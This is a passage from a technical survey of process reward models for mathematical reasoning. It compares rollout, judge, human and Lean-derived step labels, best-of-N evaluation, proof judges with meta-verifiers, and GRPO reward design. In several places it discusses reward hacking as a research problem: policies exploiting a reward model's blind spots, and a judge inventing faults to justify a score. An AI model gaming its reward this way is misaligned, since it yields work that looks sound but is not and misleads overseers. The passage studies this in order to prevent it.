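Even if unlimited rollouts and a flawless answer checker made success rates exact, a soft label could still rank an error above a sound step. Suppose the completer solves a problem 60 percent of the time. It succeeds only 10 percent of the time when the solution begins with a valid but unusual substitution, but 40 percent when it begins with an error that the completer often repairs. Sun and colleagues' ratio is 0.17 for the substitution and 0.67 for the error, so it rejects the sound step and accepts the wrong one. The hard rule accepts both, because with enough rollouts each prefix leads to at least one success.

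A stronger completer might handle the substitution, but it would probably also repair the slip more often. Relabelling could help if the PRM was trained on similar substitutions that were labelled correctly. But if completers usually fail after that kind of step, the PRM will have learned from many examples that it is bad, and its own score will match the wrong label. Someone who checked the algebra could correct the label without knowing how often any completer solves the problem from there.

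## Reward models that judge the answer instead of the steps

A PRM trained on rollout labels learns to predict success, and the clearest evidence of success in a finished solution is the final answer. Such a model can be useful for choosing solutions but poor at finding mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' work on the Qwen models shows how best-of-N, the usual test of PRMs, can miss this weakness.

### Three sources of labels, two tests

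Zhang and colleagues labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions twice, once using rollouts and once using a language-model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which checked each step. They trained one PRM on each set of labels, a third on 264,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K, and a fourth on Math-Shepherd's public data. They tested each PRM on choosing among eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets, and on finding errors in ProcessBench.

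| Training labels | Examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Math-Shepherd's rollouts | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |

The first three rank in opposite orders on the two tests, but Math-Shepherd's labels did worst on both. None of the four PRMs matched majority voting, which scored 66.2 without a reward model.

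The fairest comparison is between the rollouts and the judge, because they labelled the same solutions. Switching from the rollout labels to the judge's lowered the best-of-8 score by 0.6 points and raised the ProcessBench score by 6.4. The human-labelled data used different solutions, which GPT-4 wrote for MATH problems only. Even so, the PRM trained on it scored 50.7 on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, compared with 39.4 for the judge's labels and 19.4 for the rollout labels. The rollout labels did best only on GSM8K.

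### Why best-of-N can favour the weaker checker

Best-of-N checks only the final answer of the solution a reward model picks, so it gives full credit for a false positive, a solution that reaches the right answer through unsound steps. Suppose one ideal reward model detects every unsound step and another detects every wrong answer. If at least one of eight solutions is sound, both models pick a right answer and get the same score. If none is sound but two reach the right answer by luck, the answer model picks one of those two and succeeds. The step model rejects all eight, and if it then has to pick at random, it succeeds only a quarter of the time. Best-of-N can therefore never show that the ideal step model is better than the ideal answer model, and on some problems it makes the step model look worse.

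This explains how a reversal can happen, but the best-of-8 differences are too small to show that one did. About two thirds of the one-point gap between the rollout and human labels comes from a single test set, Minerva Math. Gadetsky and colleagues later compared ten PRMs in best-of-8 on three test sets, with three random seeds, and all ten averaged between 60.0 and 60.8 percent. Math-Shepherd's released PRM and the Qwen team's human-label PRM both averaged 60.4 percent.

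*PRMBench* (2025), the benchmark for step-level judgement, similarly compares seven PRMs. Their best-of-8 averages had a standard deviation of only 0.81 points, compared with 6.40 for their step-level scores. Rank agreement between the two, measured by Somers' D, was −0.05, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. Math-Shepherd's PRM came second in best-of-8 and last at judging steps. It is safer to conclude that best-of-8 scores are almost no guide to a PRM's ability to find errors than that they reliably rank PRMs backwards.

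### Errors in solutions with right answers

Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM found the wrong step in ProcessBench's 521 false-positive solutions. They averaged the rates for the four problem sets. Only seven of these solutions are from GSM8K, so the table also gives the rate over all 521. The last two columns compare these solutions with all the flawed solutions to MATH problems.

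| PRM | Found, average of four sets | Found, all 521 | MATH: all flawed solutions | MATH: flawed, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen team's model, Math-Shepherd labels | 3.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% | 9.6% |
| Math-Shepherd's released PRM | 13.9% | 14.0% | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 27.8% | 16.5% | 43.8% | 26.6% |
| Qwen team's model, human labels | 38.2% | 33.4% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9% | 55.7% | 68.0% | 68.1% |
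| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.1% | 65.6% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

The last two rows show the PRMs the Qwen team released. The team trained them only on solutions where rollouts and a language-model judge agreed on the first error.

A model that checks the steps should find an error about equally often whether the final answer is right or wrong. The PRM trained on human labels does this on MATH, and on the two olympiad-level sets its rate is only slightly lower when the answer is right. The Qwen team's model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels finds errors about half as often on MATH when the answer is right, and its rate on Omni-MATH falls from 4.0 to 1.2 percent. This is more likely because completers often recover from such mistakes, so the training labels mark them as good, than because errors in right-answer solutions are harder to spot, which would have lowered the human-label model's rate too.

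### Scores that depend on the last step

Zhang and colleagues also recorded where each PRM gave its lowest score. For Math-Shepherd's PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B and both versions of the implicit PRM EurusPRM, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40 percent of responses. If it fell on a random step of an eight-step solution, it would land on the last one 12.5 percent of the time. The Qwen team's released PRMs had much lower rates than the other four.

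Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers who tuned their PRMs for best-of-N turned them into something closer to ORMs. That may be part of the reason these PRMs put their lowest scores on the last step, but the training labels could produce the same pattern without any tuning. Once a solution has ended in a wrong answer, its value is zero, the lowest possible. Majority voting fails on about a third of these problems, and single solutions usually fail more often, so a perfect estimate of value would give the last step the lowest score in more than a third of responses. PRMs trained on rollouts may show this pattern because they have learned their target well.

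It is also hard to tell from scores for finished solutions what kind of model produced them. The outcome reward model Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, while Math-Shepherd's PRM, a much smaller model, scored 31.5. In best-of-8, the outcome model scored 68.9, almost the same as the best PRM's 69.3.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, saw a step scorer turn into an ORM during training. Their model predicted the probability that each prefix of a solution contained an error. They trained it on final answers by treating the highest of these probabilities as the prediction for the whole solution, reasoning that one bad step makes a solution bad. The model soon gave meaningful predictions only for the complete solution and a trivial value for every earlier prefix. The complete solution contains all the evidence needed to predict its own label, so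 training did not require the model to judge the earlier steps.

Their remedy replaces the maximum with a weighted sum. If p₁, …, p_T are the error probabilities, the prediction for the solution is

w₁p₁ + … + w_T p_T, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / [exp(p₁/α) + … + exp(p_T/α)].

This is close to the maximum when α is small and close to the average when α is large. With α = 0.2 and four lines with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, the third line has 26 percent of the weight and the fourth has 71 percent, so training adjusts both, whereas with the maximum it would adjust only the fourth. Jia, Fang and colleagues report that their method finds errors better than earlier PRMs trained on outcomes.

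They also prove that, under mild conditions and with a small enough α, the best possible model labels every prefix correctly. The proof assumes that a solution is labelled "wrong" whenever one of its steps is wrong. Labels based on final answers break this assumption in every false-positive solution. In the milk solution with cancelling errors, the answer label trains the model to treat "68 + 82 + 50 = 210" as sound, and no choice of weights can correct that.

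### Combining the step scores

The best way to combine step scores for best-of-N depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, it makes sense to multiply them or take the lowest, and either method can give a low score to a solution whose errors cancel, as in the milk problem. If the four lines score 0.98, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.95, the product is about 0.03, while the last score alone is 0.95.

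Lightman and colleagues found that their human-trained process reward model (PRM) worked slightly better when a solution's score was the product of its step scores rather than the lowest step score. The product penalises longer solutions a little. For example, ten steps that each score 0.98 have a product of 0.82, and thirty such steps have a product of 0.55.

Value estimates call for a different rule, because each one already predicts the end of the solution. Multiplying them counts the same doubt several times. Here are two solutions to a hard problem, with invented scores:

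| | Step scores | Product | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual method, right answer | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Familiar method, wrong answer | 0.80, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The low early scores in the first row mean only that the policy seldom finished from those points. This solution did finish, so its early scores no longer matter. The last score reflects this, so ranking solutions by it selects the right answer, while ranking by the product or the minimum selects the wrong one.

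Zhang and colleagues tested the three rules in best-of-8 and recommend the last score for PRMs trained on rollouts, and the product or minimum for those trained on human or judge labels. Their detailed results support this only in part:

| PRM | Last | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen team's model, Math-Shepherd labels | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Math-Shepherd's released PRM | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
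| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, trained by a similar method | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen team's model, human labels | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

The last score was best for the Qwen team's own rollout-trained model but not for the two models released by other groups. When the solutions came from a 72-billion-parameter policy, the last score lost its advantage even for the Qwen team's model (69.3, against 69.5 for the product), possibly because a real PRM's last score is noisy and combining several scores averages out some of the noise. Gadetsky and colleagues' PRM was meant to judge correctness, yet it did marginally better with the last score than with the product. The argument about value is sound for accurate scores, but a developer should still test all three rules.

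A rollout-trained PRM works as an ORM when only its last score is used, because the last step's training label only records whether the final answer is correct, and the earlier scores don't affect which solution is chosen.

### Step-level results since 2025

Models have become better at finding errors since the Qwen team's January 2025 comparison. Fan and colleagues' judge, which learned from final-answer labels but reasons in writing, scored 85.2 on ProcessBench in 2026. Poor error-finding therefore results from particular training methods and is not inevitable when models learn from answer labels.

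*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reached 74.3 with a 4-billion-parameter model and 75.8 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM had already scored 78.3, so the advance is mainly that the GPRM models are much smaller. On PRMBench, the two GPRM models scored 73.9 and 74.6, compared with 65.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 47.0 for Math-Shepherd's PRM.

GPRM reads the whole solution, including later steps, before judging a step. Hiding the later steps from an early version lowered its ProcessBench score from 72.3 to 56.3, but its PRMBench score by only 1.3 points. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues say that later steps help because a detour can look like a mistake until they show its purpose. But the later steps also include the final answer, and a wrong answer means there is an error somewhere. In one training stage, a teacher model inserted errors into solutions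 and carried their effects through the later steps. In the next, the researchers kept only continuations of a wrong step that ended in a wrong answer. A model could learn from such data to use the answer as a clue. Testing GPRM separately on solutions that have wrong steps but a right answer would show how much it relies on that clue.

A PRM can also be lenient for reasons unrelated to final answers. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepts 95.4 percent of the sound steps in PRMBench but rejects only 30.7 percent of the unsound ones. They point to an imbalance in PRM800K, where 73.1 percent of steps but only 14.2 percent of solutions are correct. A model trained to label steps one at a time can do well on such data by accepting most of them. When they instead trained a PRM to score a correct step above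 an incorrect one after the same preceding steps, the share of unsound steps accepted fell from 69.3 to 47.1 percent.

PRMs can also be too strict. *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,995 flawed solutions. On it, Skywork-PRM-7B rejected 93.0 percent of the wrong steps but accepted only 22.7 percent of the right ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had the opposite bias, rejecting 42.9 percent of the wrong steps and accepting 90.8 percent of the right ones. It also tended to flag errors too late, while Math-Shepherd's PRM flagged them too early. Late flags would be expected if a model detects a mistake only when its consequences appear, but the benchmark doesn't establish the cause.

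### When a value estimate is enough

Gadetsky and colleagues argue that a PRM can be useful in practice without "perfect localization of erroneous steps". The argument is strongest for search, where the model has to choose which unfinished solution to continue. A correct step may not bring the solution closer to the answer, so knowing that it is correct isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues accept this point and suggest combining estimates of correctness and value.

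Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for it in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on different labels and used each version to guide a smaller policy's beam search, which kept four partial solutions at a time and tried eight continuations of each. The search solved 75.2 percent of MATH500 problems when the PRM was trained on labels copied from the outcome, but only 59.8 percent when it was trained on human step labels. The policy solved 65.8 percent in single attempts, so guidance from the human-label PRM was worse than no search. However, that PRM was trained on only a fifth of PRM800K, whose solutions came from a different model, so more suitable step labels might have done better.

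Their own method uses both kinds of label. For each step t, the model estimates a probability bₜ that the step breaks a sound solution and a probability rₜ that it repairs a faulty one. The probability that the reasoning is currently sound is then

pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)rₜ.

Suppose the milk solution is sound with probability 0.95 after two lines. A third line with b = 0.70 and r = 0.02 lowers this to 0.29. If the next line corrects the subtraction, with b = 0.01 and r = 0.90, it rises again to 0.93. Human labels train the probability at each annotated step, and answer labels train only the last one, although their effect passes back through the formula to earlier steps. Gan and colleagues then removed each kind of label in turn:

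| Labels used | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| Answers only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| Human step labels only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |

Removing the step labels hardly affected best-of-N, but it lowered the beam search score by 2.7 points and the ProcessBench score by 9.6. Removing the answer labels lowered search performance far more. The answer labels reflected more than the final answer, because a language-model judge had filtered out solutions whose answer and reasoning disagreed. This may help explain why the answer-only model came within about two points of the step-only model on ProcessBench.

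GPRM's search results fit the same explanation. In a search with eight candidates per step, it completes every candidate solution before scoring the step. Each completion is effectively one rollout, so it provides evidence about value. Including the completions raised average accuracy from 48.6 to 55.0 percent and used 72 percent more tokens.

All of these search results count right answers, so they support using value estimates when a right answer is all that the user wants. If the user also needs sound reasoning, accepting false positives limits what any amount of sampling can achieve. Agrawal and colleagues derive the limit for a reward model that simply accepts or rejects each solution. Let *p* be the share of good solutions and *a* the probability of accepting a bad one. If the model accepts every good solution, then as N grows, the probability that best-of-N selects a good one approaches

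*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*].

Suppose that of every 100 solutions, 30 are sound, 10 reach the right answer by luck, and 60 have wrong answers. A perfect answer judge accepts the 40 with right answers. If "good" means having the right answer, *a* is 0 and the limit is 100 percent. If "good" means sound, *p* is 0.3 and *a* is 10/70, so the limit is 75 percent. A model that accepts half of the sound solutions and no others would approach 100 percent on both measures, though it would need more samples. Real models give graded scores and often repeat their mistakes on similar solutions, so actual limits will differ.

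Value estimates therefore work well for finding the answer to a competition problem, where nobody needs to rely on the working, but poorly for telling a student which line is wrong or for selecting solutions that another model will learn to imitate. Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the policy can learn to exploit even a reward model that finds errors well. In Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments, one policy's training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations with a PRM based on human labels.

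## Adding evidence about the steps that does not come from the answer

Final answers can't distinguish a sound step on a hard problem from a mistake that the model completing the solution often repairs. Researchers have therefore added evidence about the step itself, from language-model judges, human labels, a model's own probabilities and programs that check formal proofs. Each source corrects some of the errors that step labels inherit from final answers but introduces others.

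### Keeping only the labels that two methods agree on

Zhang and colleagues' *consensus filtering* looks for the first error in each solution in two ways. One method runs eight rollouts from each step and marks the first step from which all eight reach a wrong final answer. The other uses a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to read the solution and locate the first error. The solution stays in the training set only if the two methods agree.

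Zhang and colleagues kept about 40 percent of their 860,000 solutions. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on these did much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 scores hardly changed. Adding rollouts to the judge therefore reduced the training set without improving the PRM, and the judge still had to label all 860,000 solutions.

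In the three-million-example comparison of hard and soft labels, filtering left 1.5 million examples, and hard labels then outperformed soft ones. This makes sense because a hard label that passes the filter matches the judge's verdict, while a soft label still depends on the completer. If three of the completer's eight attempts from a sound step succeed, the step has a hard label of 1 but a soft label of 0.375.

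The filter drops disputed cases without correcting them, so it tends to lose the cases where rollouts are least reliable. If the judge is always right and each step gets eight rollouts, the filter discards 83 percent of the solutions whose mistake the completer repairs 20 percent of the time, but only 8 percent of those whose mistake it repairs 1 percent of the time. The filter nearly always keeps sound solutions to easy problems, but it often discards sound solutions to hard ones because all eight rollouts from one of their steps may fail.

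This loss seems to have done limited damage. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which the Qwen team trained on filtered data, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and accepted 85.5 percent of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 41.3 percent for the PRM trained on the 860,000 unfiltered rollout labels. The two training sets differed in more than the filter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, but it shows that a PRM trained on filtered data can still recognise sound work on hard problems.

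### Using a few step labels to direct many answer labels

Gan and colleagues' method, *reasoning state propagation*, keeps the answer labels and uses a small number of human step labels to influence which steps the answer labels affect. As described earlier, it combines break probabilities bₜ and repair probabilities into pₜ, the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t.

An answer label directly trains only the last pₜ, but its effect passes back to earlier steps. Gan and colleagues derive how strongly it pushes on each break probability, measured in log-odds:

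pₜ₋₁ × bₜ(1 − bₜ) × (Gₜ − Bₜ) / Z.

Z is the probability the model currently gives to the labelled outcome. Gₜ is the probability of that outcome if the reasoning is sound after step t, and Bₜ is the same probability if it is unsound. Training lowers the break probability when the result is positive and raises it when the result is negative.

In the milk solution that fails at the third line, the model gives the four lines break probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.70 and 0.10, with no chance of repair. The push is −0.007 on the first line and −0.24 on the third, about 35 times as strong. Outcome copying would have treated both lines as equally wrong. The method therefore protects sound steps in failed solutions, but only if the model already gives the faulty line a high break probability, which the human labels help it learn to do.

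It gives less protection against right answers reached by wrong steps. In the solution with cancelling errors, suppose the model correctly gives "68 + 82 + 50 = 210" a break probability of 0.90 and gives "210 − 24 = 176" a repair probability of only 0.05. Training on the right final answer lowers the first probability and raises the second, so the model learns to overlook the first error and to treat the second as a repair. The human labels do little to prevent the false repair because they mostly stop at the first error, which leaves the model to learn about repairs mainly from final answers. Filtering the answer labels with a language model reduces this problem.

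Gan and colleagues used three answer-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. In beam search on MATH500 with twelve continuations per partial solution, their PRM reached 79.8 percent, compared with 75.6 percent for a PRM trained on both kinds of label but scoring each prefix separately. When they stopped the answer labels from affecting earlier steps, the ProcessBench score fell from 65.8 to 61.8, so the answer labels helped the model locate errors. Setting every repair probability to zero lowered the ProcessBench score by 1.3 points and the beam search score by 3.3.

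### Labels from a model's own probabilities

Gadetsky and colleagues' *unsupervised PRM*, or uPRM, uses neither step labels nor reference answers. It starts from a language model's probabilities for a plus or minus sign written after each step. To score the claim that the first error is at step j, the method puts a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step j, and adds the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to those signs:

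score(j) = log p⁻(j) + Σ log p⁺(t) for all t < j.

Suppose the probabilities of a plus after the four lines of the failed milk solution are 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.50. Then the probability that the third line is the first error is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, or 0.51, and the probability that there is no error is 0.17.

Gadetsky and colleagues then score several solutions together. They join the marked solutions into one text, so that the model scores each one with the earlier solutions and their proposed labels as context. They use reinforcement learning to train a PRM to propose error positions with high joint scores. The joint score can be high just because every solution has the same proposed error position, so the researchers had to add a correction.

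The table gives ProcessBench scores for three ways of using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The last row comes from *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which lists results for models prompted to judge solutions in writing.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign probabilities, one solution at a time | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |
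| Written judgement, no extra training | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 |

Joint scoring helped most on the hard problems, but asking the model to write out its judgement did at least as well in every case. The uPRM still takes less compute to run because it doesn't generate text.

A uPRM uses neither a completer nor an answer checker, so it can't inherit their faults. Its labels reflect what the original model rates as plausible and consistent. If that model regularly rates an invalid argument as valid, nothing in the training data corrects the error.

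### Judges that write before they score

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) also used no reference answers, but took its labels from written judgements. Qwen3-32B checked each of about 64,000 solutions 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label of each step. The researchers then trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM on one written check per solution that matched the vote. The voted labels matched the researchers' hand labels on 89 percent of 788 steps, compared with 76 percent for labels from a single check.

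A vote among 16 checks that are each right 76 percent of the time would be right about 98 percent of the time if their mistakes were independent. The vote's lower actual accuracy suggests that many of the judge's mistakes were systematic, so more votes would not remove those mistakes.

Rahman and colleagues also tried showing the judge the reference answer. They report that the judge then tended to accept flawed steps when the final answer was right and reject sound ones when it was wrong. A judge can thus bring back the faults it was supposed to correct. Even so, the reference answer improved the results. A PRM trained on single checks scored 63.9 on ProcessBench when the judge did not see the answer and 66.4 when it did, slightly below the 67.5 from step-by-step voting without the answer.

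Writing an explanation did not always help either. The version that scored 67.5 outputs only its verdicts, and a version trained to explain each verdict scored 65.7. The strongest recent results come from models that reason at length before labelling. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to do this with reinforcement learning on PRM800K's human labels, which raised its ProcessBench score from 74.3 to 83.0. Claude Sonnet 5, a much more capable general model, scored 84.9 when prompted to do the same task, close to the 85.2 of Fan and colleagues' answer-trained judge.

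### Is a judge independent if it learned from answers?

Most strong judges are reasoning models, which developers train largely by rewarding correct final answers. Gadetsky and colleagues say their scoring model was trained without step labels, but this doesn't rule out training on final answers. If a judge's skill came from those answers, it might seem that its verdicts can't be a second source of evidence.

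A judge is more useful for cleaning labels when it rarely mislabels the same steps as the rollouts. Suppose rollouts mislabel 30 percent of steps, the judge mislabels 20 percent, and a developer keeps only the steps on which they agree. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 6 percent of steps, and about 10 percent of the remaining labels are wrong. If both are wrong on 15 percent of steps, about 19 percent of the remaining labels are wrong, which is barely better than the 20 percent error rate of the judge alone.

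A judge trained on final answers can still evaluate the step itself, so it can reject "210 − 24 = 176" even though the solution ends at 616. Feng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained on final answers but not as PRMs, scored 83.5 and 83.7 on ProcessBench, higher than any of the trained PRMs in their comparison.

They also found that models judge solutions better when they can solve the problem themselves. From their counts for Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1 judged 75 percent of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 67 percent when it couldn't. For Qwen2.5-32B, an older model, the figures were 60 and 22 percent. Part of each gap may reflect differences in difficulty among the problems. DeepSeek-R1 can evidently do more than solve the problem and compare answers, but Qwen2.5-32B's judgements may depend heavily on finding the solution.

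Learning to solve problems doesn't reliably teach a model to judge. In Feng and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, answer-only training improved both solving and judging, and judging often improved first. But when Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, its accuracy on their validation problems rose from 30.0 to 47.5 percent while its judging score on ProcessBench fell from 74.3 to 71.2. Fan and colleagues saw a similar small decline. Qwen2.5-7B-Base may have had more to gain because, unlike the other models, it was still learning to reason and follow instructions.

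A judge is least independent when it grades its own work. Feng and colleagues had models choose among their own solutions, and on difficult problems fewer than 10 percent of the solutions the models accepted were correct. This is partly because correct solutions were rare. If 2 percent of solutions are correct, and a judge accepts all of those and 20 percent of the incorrect ones, only about 9 percent of the solutions it accepts are correct. But a model that relies on a false claim when writing a solution is also likely to accept it when checking one.

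The same concern applies to evaluation. Yang and colleagues warn that a test is circular if the final judge belongs to the same model family as the judge that supplied the training reward. If the two judges share a blind spot, a policy that learned to exploit it during training may also score well on the test.

### Grading whole proofs

Proofs require a judge because they usually have no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives a score. Mathematical experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). Apart from a check on format, the judge's reward was

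1 − |its score − the expert's score|.

Rewarding the judge for giving the right score is outcome supervision. The judge could get the full reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly and inventing a fault to justify the score, just as a policy can reach the right answer by wrong steps. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the judge's written analyses and trained a second judge, the *meta-verifier*, on those grades. They multiplied the first judge's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that an invented fault could cancel the reward for a right score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy, although the quality was measured by the meta-verifier itself.

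The policy learned to write a proof and then assess it. Its reward was

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its analysis).

A policy that writes a worthless proof and claims the proof is perfect receives a reward of 0. If it instead explains accurately why the proof fails, it receives 0.24. It receives the full reward of 1 for a correct proof with an accurate assessment.

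As the proofs improved, experts needed more time to label them, and an automatic procedure replaced the experts in the last two rounds of training. The judge analysed each proof many times, and other checks tested whether the faults it reported were real. If enough analyses with the lowest score passed these checks, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof got a 1.

Running the judge repeatedly catches faults that it detects only occasionally. If each of 64 independent analyses has a 5 percent chance of detecting a fault, they all miss it 4 percent of the time. But a fault that the judge never detects passes every time, and the next judge is then trained on a label that marks the proof as sound. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

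Experts also graded the system's final proofs for three competitions. It solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These expert grades are better evidence than the paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems, where DeepSeek's own judge graded the proofs.

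*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a successor that also uses a meta-verifier's grades as a reward. It accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all accept it, and it outperformed GPT-5.5 on a held-out test. Requiring all eight to agree reduces false positives but increases false negatives. If the checks err independently and each misses a flaw half the time, all eight miss it only 0.4 percent of the time. But if each wrongly rejects a sound proof 5 percent of the time, about a third of sound proofs fail.

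Even expert grades are an imprecise standard. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade 48 of the results from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58 percent of the time and were within one point 85 percent of the time. None of the 20 language models tested agreed with the human grades as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

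### Checking every step by machine

A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the assumptions and what has already been proved, so a false-positive solution is impossible as long as the formal theorem matches the intended one.

An accept-or-reject reward gives an almost complete proof the same 0 as a hopeless one. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) points out that this signal is sparse and limits learning from partial progress.

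Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean to label each step of ordinary written proofs. Claude models wrote each proof as a series of sentences, with a formal step beside each sentence, and couldn't see Lean's response. The method labelled sentences before the first formal failure "correct" and the rest "incorrect". A second model call then checked whether the failure was mathematical or a problem with the formal code, and whether the sentences in accepted proofs matched the formal steps. The final collection has 10,634 proofs and 152,005 labelled steps.

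They trained Qwen3-4B on these labels and compared it with versions trained on other data. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench consist of difficult competition problems, and LeanPRM-Bench is a held-out set from their own collection.

| Training of the judge | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 74.3 |
| Solving problems, answer rewards | 48.3 | 33.6 | 52.4 | 71.2 |
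| Human step labels (PRM800K) | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 83.0 |
| Lean step labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 74.9 |

The Lean labels worked best for proofs, and the human labels worked best for shorter solutions with final answers. Some of the advantage on proofs may come from training on proofs rather than from the Lean labels, since the researchers didn't train a judge on the same proofs with labels from another source. The practical gain was also modest, with the Lean-trained judge picking a correct proof from 16 attempts at an olympiad problem 35.9 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for a random choice.

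Lean nearly eliminates false-positive labels but creates many false-negative ones, because a sound sentence can be paired with a faulty formal step. Claude Opus 5 audited 99 proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 that Lean had passed, but found no error in 20 of the 47 that had failed. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed every proof whose first failure appeared to be a problem with the formal code. In the two largest remaining groups, which account for about half of the failed proofs, the auditor still considered 13 of every 30 rejected steps sound. A weak completer also causes false negatives in rollout labels.

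The formal statement may still differ from the intended problem. If someone translates the problem about Mrs. Lim's milk and omits the 24 gallons she has left, Lean will accept a valid proof that she earned 700 dollars. If the translator instead writes two contradictory assumptions, such as a total of 200 gallons and a total of 150, Lean will accept a proof that she earned any sum at all. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used a language model to discard badly posed statements and proofs whose words and formal steps did not match, so this part of their method is only as reliable as that model. A person can usually read a formal statement much faster than a proof, but in research mathematics the statement may depend on long definitions that only a specialist can check.

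## Combining answer rewards and step rewards in reinforcement learning

Even with a good step score, what a policy learns depends on how the reward formula combines that score with the answer check. The formula determines which signal takes priority when the two disagree. Some formulas let a policy increase its reward by exploiting the step score. Others prevent this by giving priority to the answer check, even when the check is wrong.

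### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Let A be the weight that GRPO gives a solution, which is its reward standardised within the group. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the solution. Training then maximises the average over all tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, making a token in a solution with positive weight more than 20 percent more probable brings no further gain. For a negative weight, the gain stops once the token is 20 percent less probable.

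Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or doubling them all, leaves A unchanged, so only the relative differences between rewards matter. When the reward is a weighted sum of step scores and answer checks, and every answer in a group is wrong, each solution's reward is just λ × (step score), and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. The PRM alone then determines the update, and a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 0.99.

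Groups with no right answers are common. According to *VeriGate*, a Qwen2.5 policy with 1.5 billion parameters got no right answers on 45.6 percent of MATH problems before training and 39.9 percent after one pass through the data. On DAPO-MATH, a harder set, the figures were 82.9 and 78.2 percent. PRM scores also matched answer correctness less closely on harder problems, so a small λ doesn't limit the PRM's influence where it is least reliable.

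### The step rewards already in GRPO

Solutions in a GRPO group often begin with the same words. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that answer-only GRPO in effect gives each shared opening its own reward, equal to the average result of the solutions that contain it. Steps in the same solution can therefore receive different rewards, even though GRPO seems to treat them alike.

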